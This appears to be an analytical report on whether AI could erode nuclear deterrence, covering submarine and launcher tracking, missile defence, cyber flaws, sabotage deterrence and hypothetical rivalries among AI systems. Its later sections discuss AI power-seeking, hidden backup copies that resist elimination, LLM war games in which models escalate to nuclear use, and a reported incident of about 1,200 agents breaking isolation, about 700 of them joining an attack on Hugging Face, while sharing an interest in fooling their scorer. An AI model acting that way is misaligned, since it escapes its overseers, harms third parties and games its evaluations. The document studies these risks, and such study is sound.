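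In the earlier formula for the size of a retaliatory force, *N* / (*s* × *p*), AI could lower *s*, the share of warheads that survives a first strike, and *p*, the share that gets past defences. It would not change *N*, the number of warheads that must land, which depends on the enemy's cities. On the 2001 count, China needs about 155 surviving warheads to threaten a quarter of the American population. It would need an arsenal of 310 if half survived and 1,550 if a tenth survived. There would still be a sufficient arsenal size, but it would rise as American AI improved.

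In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to break a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all of the victim's weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever the victim launched. They doubt that AI will soon make any of these reliable, though they are less sure of this if AI advances very rapidly.

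### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's noise. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searcher. Missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI could help detect submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be useful separately, such as sound recordings, readings from magnetic detectors, which respond to a steel hull, and radar images of the sea surface, where a moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* envisages swarms of cheap drones doing this, but notes that sending data in real time from deep water is still a distant prospect.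 A drone would have to surface or find an underwater relay station to report its findings.

Much of the difficulty in finding submarines is statistical. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. Suppose software makes a million such decisions an hour and is wrong once in 100,000. It will raise 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten real submarines. Making it less sensitive reduces the false alarms but causes it to miss more submarines. Better AI could ease this trade-off, though it can't recover a signal that the ocean has already scrambled.

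The submarines also move while the search goes on. If *T* is the time a searcher would need to sweep an area once, a random search finds a given submarine by time *t* with probability

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

After one sweep's worth of searching, the chance of having found a given submarine is 63 percent. After three it is 95 percent, but the chance of having found all ten is only 60 percent. The searcher must also keep following the ones it found early. A single submarine that escapes can make the attack a disaster, because a fully loaded American submarine carries several times the 51 warheads needed to threaten a quarter of Russia's population.

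Submarines can exploit these weaknesses cheaply, for example with a decoy loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Russia and China keep their submarines in protected waters near home, where they can lay mines, install sensors and attack intruders. Stefanick argues that most new detection technology will therefore help the side protecting submarines first, because it is easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean. He expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for 20 years and beyond.

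Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, could improve detection. He judged that the gain would be incremental and that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades was highly unlikely. Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, is more open to the possibility that drones, new sensors and advanced computing will break the long stalemate between submarines and the forces that hunt them.

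*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest recent case on the other side. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, plus satellites that pulse laser light into the sea and could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle and AI will reduce it. Stefanick, however, knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find deep, slow submarines. If the radar can't find them, building a thousand satellites instead of ten would not help much, and AI would have to produce a working sensor as well as cut costs.

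### Tracking missile trucks

Trucks are easier to see than submarines, and satellites have become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare a French imaging satellite of the 1980s, which weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, with a modern one that weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and shows details 20 times finer. Two of the old satellites could photograph a given place once a day. The modern satellites' operator has 21 in orbit, enough to photograph a place six times a day, and plans to have 30.

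Those satellites produce more images than analysts can study. AI is good at analyzing images, and some of the training material comes from parades in which China drove its launchers through Beijing. Once software has found a launcher, the attacker still has to hit it before it drives too far away.

The table uses Oelrich's 2001 assumptions that a truck can drive 30 kilometres an hour in any direction and that a one-megaton explosion wrecks trucks over 60 square kilometres. The last column converts his figure to modern 475-kiloton warheads.

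| Time between the last sighting and the explosion | Area the truck could have reached | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 45,000 km² | 1,240 |
| 48 minutes | 1,800 km² | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 700 km² | 19 |
| 10 minutes | 80 km² | 2 to 3 |

Six photographs a day leave gaps of about four hours, and 30 leave gaps of 48 minutes. Even if a satellite tracked the truck constantly, the truck could still move during the missile's flight, which takes about 30 minutes for land-based missiles between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale suggests shortening the flight by firing from submarines on a low path, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. With constant tracking and missiles that fast, an attack on 100 trucks would take a few hundred warheads, which the United States has. An attacker that could redirect its missiles in flight would need fewer.

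The defender's simplest response is to drive faster. Doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, so the bottom row rises to about nine warheads. If 100 launchers travel with 300 convincing decoys, the attacker has to cover four times as many vehicles. Launchers can also move under cloud, hide in tunnels or drive beneath netting. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that studies predicting the launchers' vulnerability assume armies will operate them badly, and that simple changes in how they move would keep them safe today.

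None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, and some do not require more warheads. But they create risks. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its launchers may send them out earlier in a crisis or let junior commanders fire them. So the arsenal could stop growing while the danger of using it by mistake increased.

### Cheaper interceptors

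Missile defence has been a losing competition because stopping a missile costs more than building one. Pimpale's main argument is that AI could reverse this for the side that leads in AI. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mostly by replacing engineers and administrators. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack.

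His example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, though. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and leave the two sides paying the same. For Golden Dome's satellite interceptors, it would reduce the earlier cost ratio of 72 to one against the defender to about seven to one.

Pimpale bases his estimate on the accounts of two companies that launch rockets. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration 21 or 22 percent, and building and launching 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all research, development and administration free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of building and launching, some of which pays for technicians, metal and fuel.

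Young rocket companies also spend heavily on designing products they have not yet sold in large numbers. Saving on design would matter much less if the cost were spread over tens of thousands of identical interceptors. Pimpale's argument about components is better. He points out that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. Much of that price pays for testing and for design work spread over few sales. AI could make such components cheaper, but so could ordinary mass production, which a rival without advanced AI can also use.

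Even a perfect missile defense would not stop Russia's nuclear torpedo, which travels underwater, or a bomb that a state smuggled into a port.

### Command networks and the certainty an attacker needs

An attacker could try to block the order to launch nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. AI could make this easier by finding ways into the computers that carry warnings and orders. Of the ways AI might threaten these networks, Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible, though also the hardest to assess. Nuclear states have built redundant networks, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system intended to retaliate if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack might therefore delay retaliation without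 preventing it.

An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. It could practise against a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence, and a trial run on the real network could look like the start of a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk.

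Certainty matters less to strategists who would settle for reducing the damage. Suppose AI helped the United States destroy 95 percent of China's 620 warheads. About 31 would survive, and if four in five worked, about 25 would arrive. That is far below McNamara's threshold, but it could still destroy 25 cities. Kroenig and Jervis disagreed about whether a president would accept that risk, and better sensors can't resolve that disagreement.

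AI could also help the side hiding its forces. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that it will improve military deception by producing false signals and better decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with the view that AI will create opportunities for a disarming strike, and summarises Geist's view of AI as a "fog of war machine".

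Timing could still give an attacker an opening. For a while during the Cold War, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets eventually adapted. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can respond. Rivals would notice a network of underwater sensors or thousands of new satellites, but they might not notice better software for reading data that the United States already collects.

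This invisibility gives a rival a reason to prepare before it has seen any threat, as McNamara did when he bought extra warheads to counter Soviet interceptors that never appeared. The independence premise therefore weakens even if AI never finds a submarine, because the possibility alone can persuade a cautious government that *s* is about to fall. That government will then add launchers, decoys or warheads until it feels safe.

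### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also use AI to become so rich that its rivals' weapons mattered less. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, published in August 2025, examines whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone.

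When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this could change once AI can do nearly all human work. AI systems and robots could then build more of themselves and improve their own designs, so that each doubling of the economy took less time than the one before. If one country started a few months earlier, its output would become an ever larger multiple of its rival's.

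In the table's illustrative calculation, one country starts with 25 percent of world output, and the rest of the world follows the same path six months later. The first doubling takes a year in every case.

| Growth of the leader's economy | Leader's share if every doubling takes a year | Leader's share if each doubling takes 20% less time | Leader's share if each doubling takes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
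| 2 times | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 32 times | 32% | 43% | 74% |
| 1,024 times | 32% | 72% | 99% |

The leader reaches 99 percent only in the last column, where its tenth doubling would take less than a day. With the milder speed-up, the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks and the leader ends with 72 percent. Forethought concludes that the leader could produce more than 99 percent of global output, but only if it tried hard to.

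The argument is weakest on physical bottlenecks. Mines, power stations and factories take time to build, and some work may remain beyond machines for years. If a tenth of the work in an economy still needs people, and nothing else can replace it, moving every worker into that tenth raises output by at most ten times. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and noted that the world economy has never grown by 30 percent in a year. Even at that rate, an economy takes about two and a half years to double and 26 years to grow a thousandfold.

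Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that growth could speed up in stages, as AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and eventually uses much smaller and faster machines. The first stage needs the fewest inventions, because workers with expert instructions could use existing factories. The table depends on the later stages, for which there is much less evidence.

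The rest of the world also has to stay behind, but countries copy each other, buy each other's products and hire each other's experts. Copying can be slow. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that average income in Britain rose from about five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. But Mali is a poor guide to China, which already has advanced factories and AI companies. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that spying would become much harder once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. He thought even a small country could then outgrow everyone else, if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

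Limits on growth would make the lead temporary. If the leader reached 1,024 times its starting size and could grow no further, the others would reach the same size six months later and the leader's share would return to 25 percent. Such an economic lead is decisive only if the leader uses it before the others catch up, for instance by building something that stops them.

### Wealth and an opponent that can retaliate

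A country can be far richer than its opponent without being able to control it. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot control Russia either. In terms of Kroenig's model, becoming richer does not by itself reduce the damage a state would suffer in a nuclear war, and it gives the state more to lose.

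Wealth would matter if the leader could turn it into protection. A country with 99 percent of world output would have 99 times the resources of everyone else combined. It could spend 72 times as much as a rival spent on missiles, the ratio in the Golden Dome calculation, without bearing a heavier burden than the rival. At 72 percent of output, it would have less than three times the resources of the rest and could not afford that ratio. Extreme growth could eventually break the nuclear stalemate by giving the leader better defences and the ability to find rivals' weapons, but a larger economy alone would not be enough. The satellites and interceptors would also take years to deploy, and rivals would see this happening while they still had their missiles.

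In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about the race to build AI that outperforms people at most work. If such AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If it undermines deterrence, countries will take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to strike back, whoever is ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it had a usable advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

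The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put every state in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, by spying, hacking, damaging power plants or, at worst, bombing data centres. If each state expects this, it may decide not to try for dominance.

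The comparison with assured destruction is weak on timing. A state that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, while still unsure how close the rival is. Doubt usually makes leaders hesitate to launch a nuclear attack, but here it could push them to strike early. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only before the lead is large, because after that the leading state already has the AI.

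The amount of sabotage capability a state needs may not level off either. Suppose a rival spreads its work over ten data centres, any one of which could finish it. A saboteur with a 90 percent chance of disabling each centre has only a 35 percent chance of disabling all ten. To have a 90 percent chance overall, it needs a 99 percent chance at each site, and more sites would raise that figure. If the project needs all ten centres, disabling any one would stop it. The required effort therefore depends on how the rival designs its project, which the rival can change more easily than it can rearrange the cities threatened by assured destruction.

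The effects of sabotage are also temporary. If an attack sets a project back three months, the saboteur has to succeed four times a year to keep it from advancing. A nuclear state could destroy large data centres with a small number of the missiles it already has, but it would have to keep improving its knowledge of what the rival is doing and where.

Published objections focus on these problems. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that a state might not see how far its rival had progressed, might doubt that sabotage would work for long, and might fear retaliation. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* contends that the threats make miscalculation more likely and do not produce a stable equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* objects that the proposed measures already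 amount to a hot war, and questions the assumption that a negotiated halt to AI development is less realistic.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage such a rival whether or not anyone endorses the theory, and that governments should look for ways to keep the situation stable. Steps suggested in the original paper include making the likely sequence of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

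The prediction that states would have a motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects is plausible, but that motive alone would not be enough for stable deterrence. The United States had a motive to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons, yet it did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, when it alone had the bomb. Deterrence by sabotage would also depend partly on nuclear weapons, since a state that could not retaliate would be taking a great risk by bombing a stronger rival's data centres.

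### Software flaws as a present test

AI is already changing both attack and defence in cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought it would eventually be possible to find and fix every flaw in a given program. This is the end point of the paper's ten-flaw model.

Defenders had not reached that point in August 2025, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. Together, the teams' systems found 54 and fixed 43, or 61 percent of those planted. In the ten-flaw model, a defender with that record would leave about four flaws open, and an attacker may need only one. The systems did much better than in the previous year's semifinal, and they also found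 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

The leading models of 2026 can find serious, previously unknown flaws in major software, write working attacks and suggest repairs. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, as an example. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access first to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could start on repairs. At the time, they had fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws. Those are Anthropic's own claims, and the share was low partly because it had only recently reported the flaws.

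Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered more direct evidence that month. It had fixed 22 security flaws found by an earlier Anthropic model, and then 271 found by an early version of Mythos. Mozilla took this as a sign that defenders could eventually find them all. The jump is also evidence that the earlier search missed many flaws, because a stronger model should have found few new ones if Firefox were close to saturation. The searches may have differed in effort, so the comparison is rough. A better test will be how many flaws the next few models find in the same code.

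Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. A browser can update itself within days, but hospitals and power companies may run old software for years, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Programmers also keep adding new code, much of it now written by AI. The evidence so far suggests that defenders could approach saturation in a few well-maintained programs, while the total number of exploitable systems remains large.

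Nuclear command networks could fall on either side of that divide. Their owners can run AI over their own code, which an attacker first has to steal, and they have strong reasons to pay for repairs. But some of the equipment is old, and changing it requires long testing. If defenders closed nearly every flaw, command networks would become safer, but so would the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to sabotage. A state that wanted to stop a competitor's AI project would then have fewer covert ways to do it, and would be left with options such as bombing.

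## Whether rival AI systems would reach a point of enough

So far, AI has been a tool of the governments that hold the weapons. Some researchers think that AI systems may one day control money, factories and weapons themselves, and that several such systems might distrust one another as states do. None exists yet, so any account of how they would behave is conjecture. The closest experiments have language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, play national leaders. The four premises of the sufficiency argument are still useful, because they show what would have to be true of such rivals for their buildup to stop.

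### What a rival with copies can lose

McNamara assumed that no government would accept the deaths of a quarter of its people, an irreversible loss. If an attack destroys an AI system's computers, a surviving copy of its software can run on other computers and keep the same goals. Such a rival might therefore treat the loss of most of its computers as a recoverable setback.

The damage an AI would find unacceptable depends on its goals. A single bomb aimed at a forest might deter an AI that wanted only to preserve that forest, however many copies of itself it had. An AI that wanted its own program to keep running would fear losing the last copy. One with broad ambitions would mostly fear losing computing capacity and the time needed to rebuild it.

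In an invented example, an AI has 100 computing sites. The second-largest has half the capacity of the largest, the third-largest has a third, and so on down to the smallest, which has 1 percent. An attacker destroys the largest sites first. The last column gives the number of doublings needed to get back to the original capacity, assuming that the surviving capacity doubles at a steady rate.

| Sites destroyed | Share of capacity destroyed | Capacity destroyed per added site (percentage points) | Doublings needed to recover |
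|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 69% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 87% | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 80 | 96% | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 99 | 99.8% | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.2 | never recovers |

The capacity figures show diminishing returns, as McNamara's did. The first 50 strikes destroy 87 percent of capacity and the next 50 only 13 percent, so an attacker who wanted to destroy most of it would have little reason to launch more than 50.

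Recovery time follows a different curve, because the number of doublings needed to recover is log₂(1 / share of capacity surviving). Losing 87 percent of capacity sets a rival back about three years if capacity doubles every year, and about nine months if it doubles every three months. The first ten strikes set the rival back 0.12 doublings each, the next 40 about 0.04 each, and the 81st to 99th about 0.24 each. The return on each additional strike falls and then rises, much as a defender looking for software flaws gains most from finding the last one. An attacker that aims to hold a rival back therefore has no natural stopping point until every site is on its target list.

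Steady doubling is an optimistic assumption, because a surviving site needs chips and electricity to expand, and advanced chips come from a small number of factories that take years to build. An attacker who destroyed those factories could delay recovery far longer with far fewer weapons. The number of factories would then limit how many weapons were useful, as the number of Soviet cities did for McNamara. This limit would last only until machines could build new chip factories quickly.

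Computing sites, unlike Soviet cities, are part of the buildup as well as targets, so the rival can also change the curve by building more of them. If it adds 100 smaller sites that continue the same pattern, its total capacity rises by only 13 percent, but the attacker needs 92 strikes instead of 50 to destroy 87 percent. If it builds a duplicate of every existing site, the attacker needs 100 strikes.

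Hidden backups need only storage. Suppose an AI hides 20 copies of its software, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The attacker has only a 36 percent chance of destroying all 20, and a 13 percent chance if there are 40. The backups don't change how much capacity each strike destroys, but they make it very hard to eliminate the AI. If one backup can get hold of a computer the size of the smallest site, the AI can recover in nine doublings of capacity instead of never recovering.

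### Whether the need for arms would follow the rival's

A copy on a disk cannot retaliate, so an AI that relied on deterrence would need hidden weapons as well as hidden copies of itself. The number of weapons it needed would stay fixed only if rivals could not keep getting better at finding them.

Several features of AI make it doubtful that rival systems would reach a point of enough. A system that can do research can run many copies of itself, so a rival with more computers can probably search faster for new sensors or new ways into a network. Self-expanding industry could also give one AI system a decisive strategic advantage, just as it could give one to a state. And if the outcome of the rivalry depends on the ratio of the two sides' forces, the buildup grows with the economy.

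Copying itself also protects an AI less against software attacks than against bombs. Identical copies have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them. The AI could vary its copies, but then it would have to be sure that the altered versions still shared its goals.

Surveillance is more likely to reach saturation. Large computing sites need power lines and give off heat, so satellites can find them, and once satellites watch all of them continuously, more satellites add little. But satellites would not detect a copy of an AI system stored on a hidden disk. Rivals might then be able to destroy most of each other's computing capacity without being able to eliminate each other, a situation fairly close to the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War.

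Distance could also protect rivals that were far apart in space. Suppose each side's forces double every year and an attack takes five years to arrive. The defender will have 32 times its original strength by then, so an equally strong rival would gain nothing by attacking. On Earth a missile arrives in half an hour, so the defender gains nothing from the delay. Even in space, a rival more than 32 times as large could still attack, and the protection would disappear if both sides ran out of energy or materials to expand with.

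### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if extra resources stop helping after some point, as with keeping a building at a certain temperature. More resources always help with an insatiable goal, such as making as many copies of something as possible. An AI with only satiable goals might seem likely to stop acquiring resources once it had enough.

Many AI safety researchers expect advanced systems to seek power whatever their final goals, since power is useful for almost anything. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines that claim and cites two critics. Gallow accepts that very different agents would share some intermediate goals but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the mathematical arguments for power-seeking prove much less than people have thought.

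*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds the practical objection that an AI judging every step by its effect on a single goal would have too many possible plans to evaluate, particularly if it first pursued something as open-ended as power. That would count against a perfect maximiser, but an arms buildup doesn't require such complete planning, since governments have always built missiles without working out every consequence.

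Most agents have several goals. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a set of preferences is insatiable if any one of them is. If nine of an AI's goals need one power station each and the tenth can use any number, the AI always has a use for another power station.

This AI could have a use for more without being willing to fight for it. Suppose it values its nine satisfied goals at 90 and everything it could win in a war at 10. By the formula for brinkmanship, *V* / (*V* + *D*), it should accept at most a 10 percent risk of losing everything. It would still take whatever it could get safely, so its tenth goal would pose the greatest danger to rivals too weak to resist.

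Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have this kind of caution, by making each extra unit of resources worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. For example, if it valued money at the square root of the amount, the $40 would be worth 6.3 to it and the gamble 5. An AI that valued every dollar equally would take the gamble. The main purpose of the proposal is to let people pay badly trained AIs not to rebel, but the same caution would make rival AIs more willing to settle for a share of resources.

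Caution could also make rival AI systems arm more. A cautious AI that distrusts its neighbours wants extra weapons as insurance, much as McNamara planned against six bad outcomes at once. Unlike the rivals in the ratio contest, an AI whose other goals are all satisfied gives up nothing by spending its spare resources on defence. It therefore stops only if more weapons would not make it safer or would provoke others.

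*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar problem. If developers give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide, it may concentrate on helping them. But if it also wants to take power from them, satisfying its other wants removes a distraction from that goal.

The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Animals are an imperfect guide, though, because no animal species can double its numbers overnight or wipe out a competitor in an afternoon. The examples we can observe also leave out the species that lost such contests and died out.

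### Language models in command of states

Governments also bought weapons, including some of the Minuteman missiles, because the armed services wanted them. An AI made up of copies with a single goal would have no such interests to satisfy. But a large system might consist of many agents, each with its own task and need for computers, and they could compete for budgets much as the Air Force and Navy did.

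AI systems may find it harder to give up the pursuit of prestige. A reputation for never giving way is useful to any agent that will face several rivals, so an AI could care about its standing without being vain. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not Keith Payne, the critic of McNamara's method) found language models reasoning this way. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the models chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

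None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated in only 25 percent of 268 cases. In a game between two copies of Claude, one escalated sharply, reasoning that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." The two copies had the same training but were instructed to lead opposing countries, and they began using nuclear weapons on the fourth turn.

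A larger arsenal did not protect a model that its opponents expected to hold back. GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' combined nuclear strength in the open-ended games, yet lost all four that it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight. There were few games, and those with a deadline also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

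Payne's instructions encouraged some of this behaviour. In several scenarios he told the models that they could lose allies by backing down, and one of the leaders they played was inclined to take risks. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about Cold War resolve. Most importantly, they chose what to do in a crisis and did not decide how many weapons to buy, so the games cannot show whether they would have bought more than they needed.

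An older experiment comes closer to that question. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations run in 2023 in which eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. The countries could build up their forces or disarm, and disarming improved their political stability and their influence abroad. Military capacity still rose for every model in every scenario, including the one that began with no attack. Rivera and colleagues guessed from the models' written reasoning that the models equated military spending with security.

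That is a buildup, but not necessarily an excessive one, since nobody had worked out how much capacity would be enough for each country. Fourteen turns are also too few to show where the rise would have ended. All five models are now several generations old.

The newest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has more mixed results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked whether a country such as Japan or Iran should pursue nuclear weapons, every model chose not to at least 99 percent of the time. When asked whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers.

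The wording of the choices explains some of the refusals. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of the arms control questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on conditions. Their answers were also unstable, with all five runs of the same arms control question agreeing only 65 percent of the time. A model that almost always turns down a first nuclear weapon may simply have learned the usual human view of proliferation. None of the questions covered whether a country with 1,000 warheads would want 1,200.

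### Promises and merged goals

Intelligent rivals may fail to agree to stop an arms buildup even when it is wasteful. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, and asks why rational, intelligent agents would ever end up in one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard answers for states. Rivals may hide their real strength, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

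Rapid growth makes the second problem worse. Suppose two equal AIs dispute 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 units by going to war. Each expects 40 from fighting now, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. But if one of them will have an 80 percent chance of winning next year, it can then demand at least 70. The other would get at most 30, so it does better to attack now. Both would prefer a binding promise that the rising side will leave its rival 45, but the promise doesn't help if the rising side can break it.

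Even non-binding promises may help. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a simple game in which each player could attack or hold back, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by striking first while the other side held back, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four sets of rules.

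| Rules | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

Some of the increase with three players may come from having one more player who could attack. When wars happened in the two-player games of unknown length, they almost always began in the first round, so the players had little time to build or lose trust. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as a guide to how states behave. In his game, as in Payne's, players did not have to choose between weapons and anything else.

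A rival would want to inspect another AI's program before relying on its promise, and nobody can yet do this well enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers training AI to follow instructions that require respect for other countries' sovereignty, but notes that current training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. More capable AI might solve these problems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems could monitor agreements and mediate disputes, but warns that they could make conflicts faster and larger.

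As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains, a country that opens its weapons to inspectors may reveal secrets that help an attacker, even if the inspections work. Political scientists have blamed this for the failure of many arms treaties. The problem is worst for technology with both civilian and military uses. Letting a rival inspect an AI's software may reveal exactly which flaws to attack, and the computers running it could switch from designing medicines to planning a war within minutes.

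Rivals might instead replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both their goals. The potential gain is large. If two AIs with 100 units each fight a ratio contest with a decisiveness of 1, they spend half on arms and each has 50 left for its own goal. A merged system that gave the two goals equal weight would have 100 for each, because it would have no rival to arm against.

But if a merger gives the stronger side more weight, each side has a reason to build as much as it can beforehand. Each would also need proof that the other had kept no copy of its old self, and the hidden backups that make an AI hard to destroy would make such proof hard to get.

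An accident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can at least act together in large numbers. OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on computer security tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They divided the work and developed rules for coordinating it. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

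That willingness is the closest thing to evidence about how copies treat a loss to one of them. It may be weak evidence, since many of these agents had impossible tasks and so had little to lose. They also shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. METR relied heavily on other AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records. The incident shows agents with a common aim acting together. It is almost no evidence about whether agents with opposing aims could agree to disarm, even if they differ only in their instructions, as the two copies of Claude in Payne's game did.

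Two AIs that agreed to stop building missiles might instead race to claim land, mines and energy, since whichever held more would be stronger if the agreement collapsed. Merging would end both races between them, but the merged system would still have a reason to arm if a third AI remained outside it.

### What would be left for people

If the arms race between rival AI systems never reached saturation, arms would take a large share of output, and people would have a claim only on what remained. They might get something if the rivals needed human workers or wanted human allies. Satiable rivals with secure defences could leave many resources unused. If the rivals merged, they would free the resources that had gone into arms, but an insatiable merged system would use them for its own goals.

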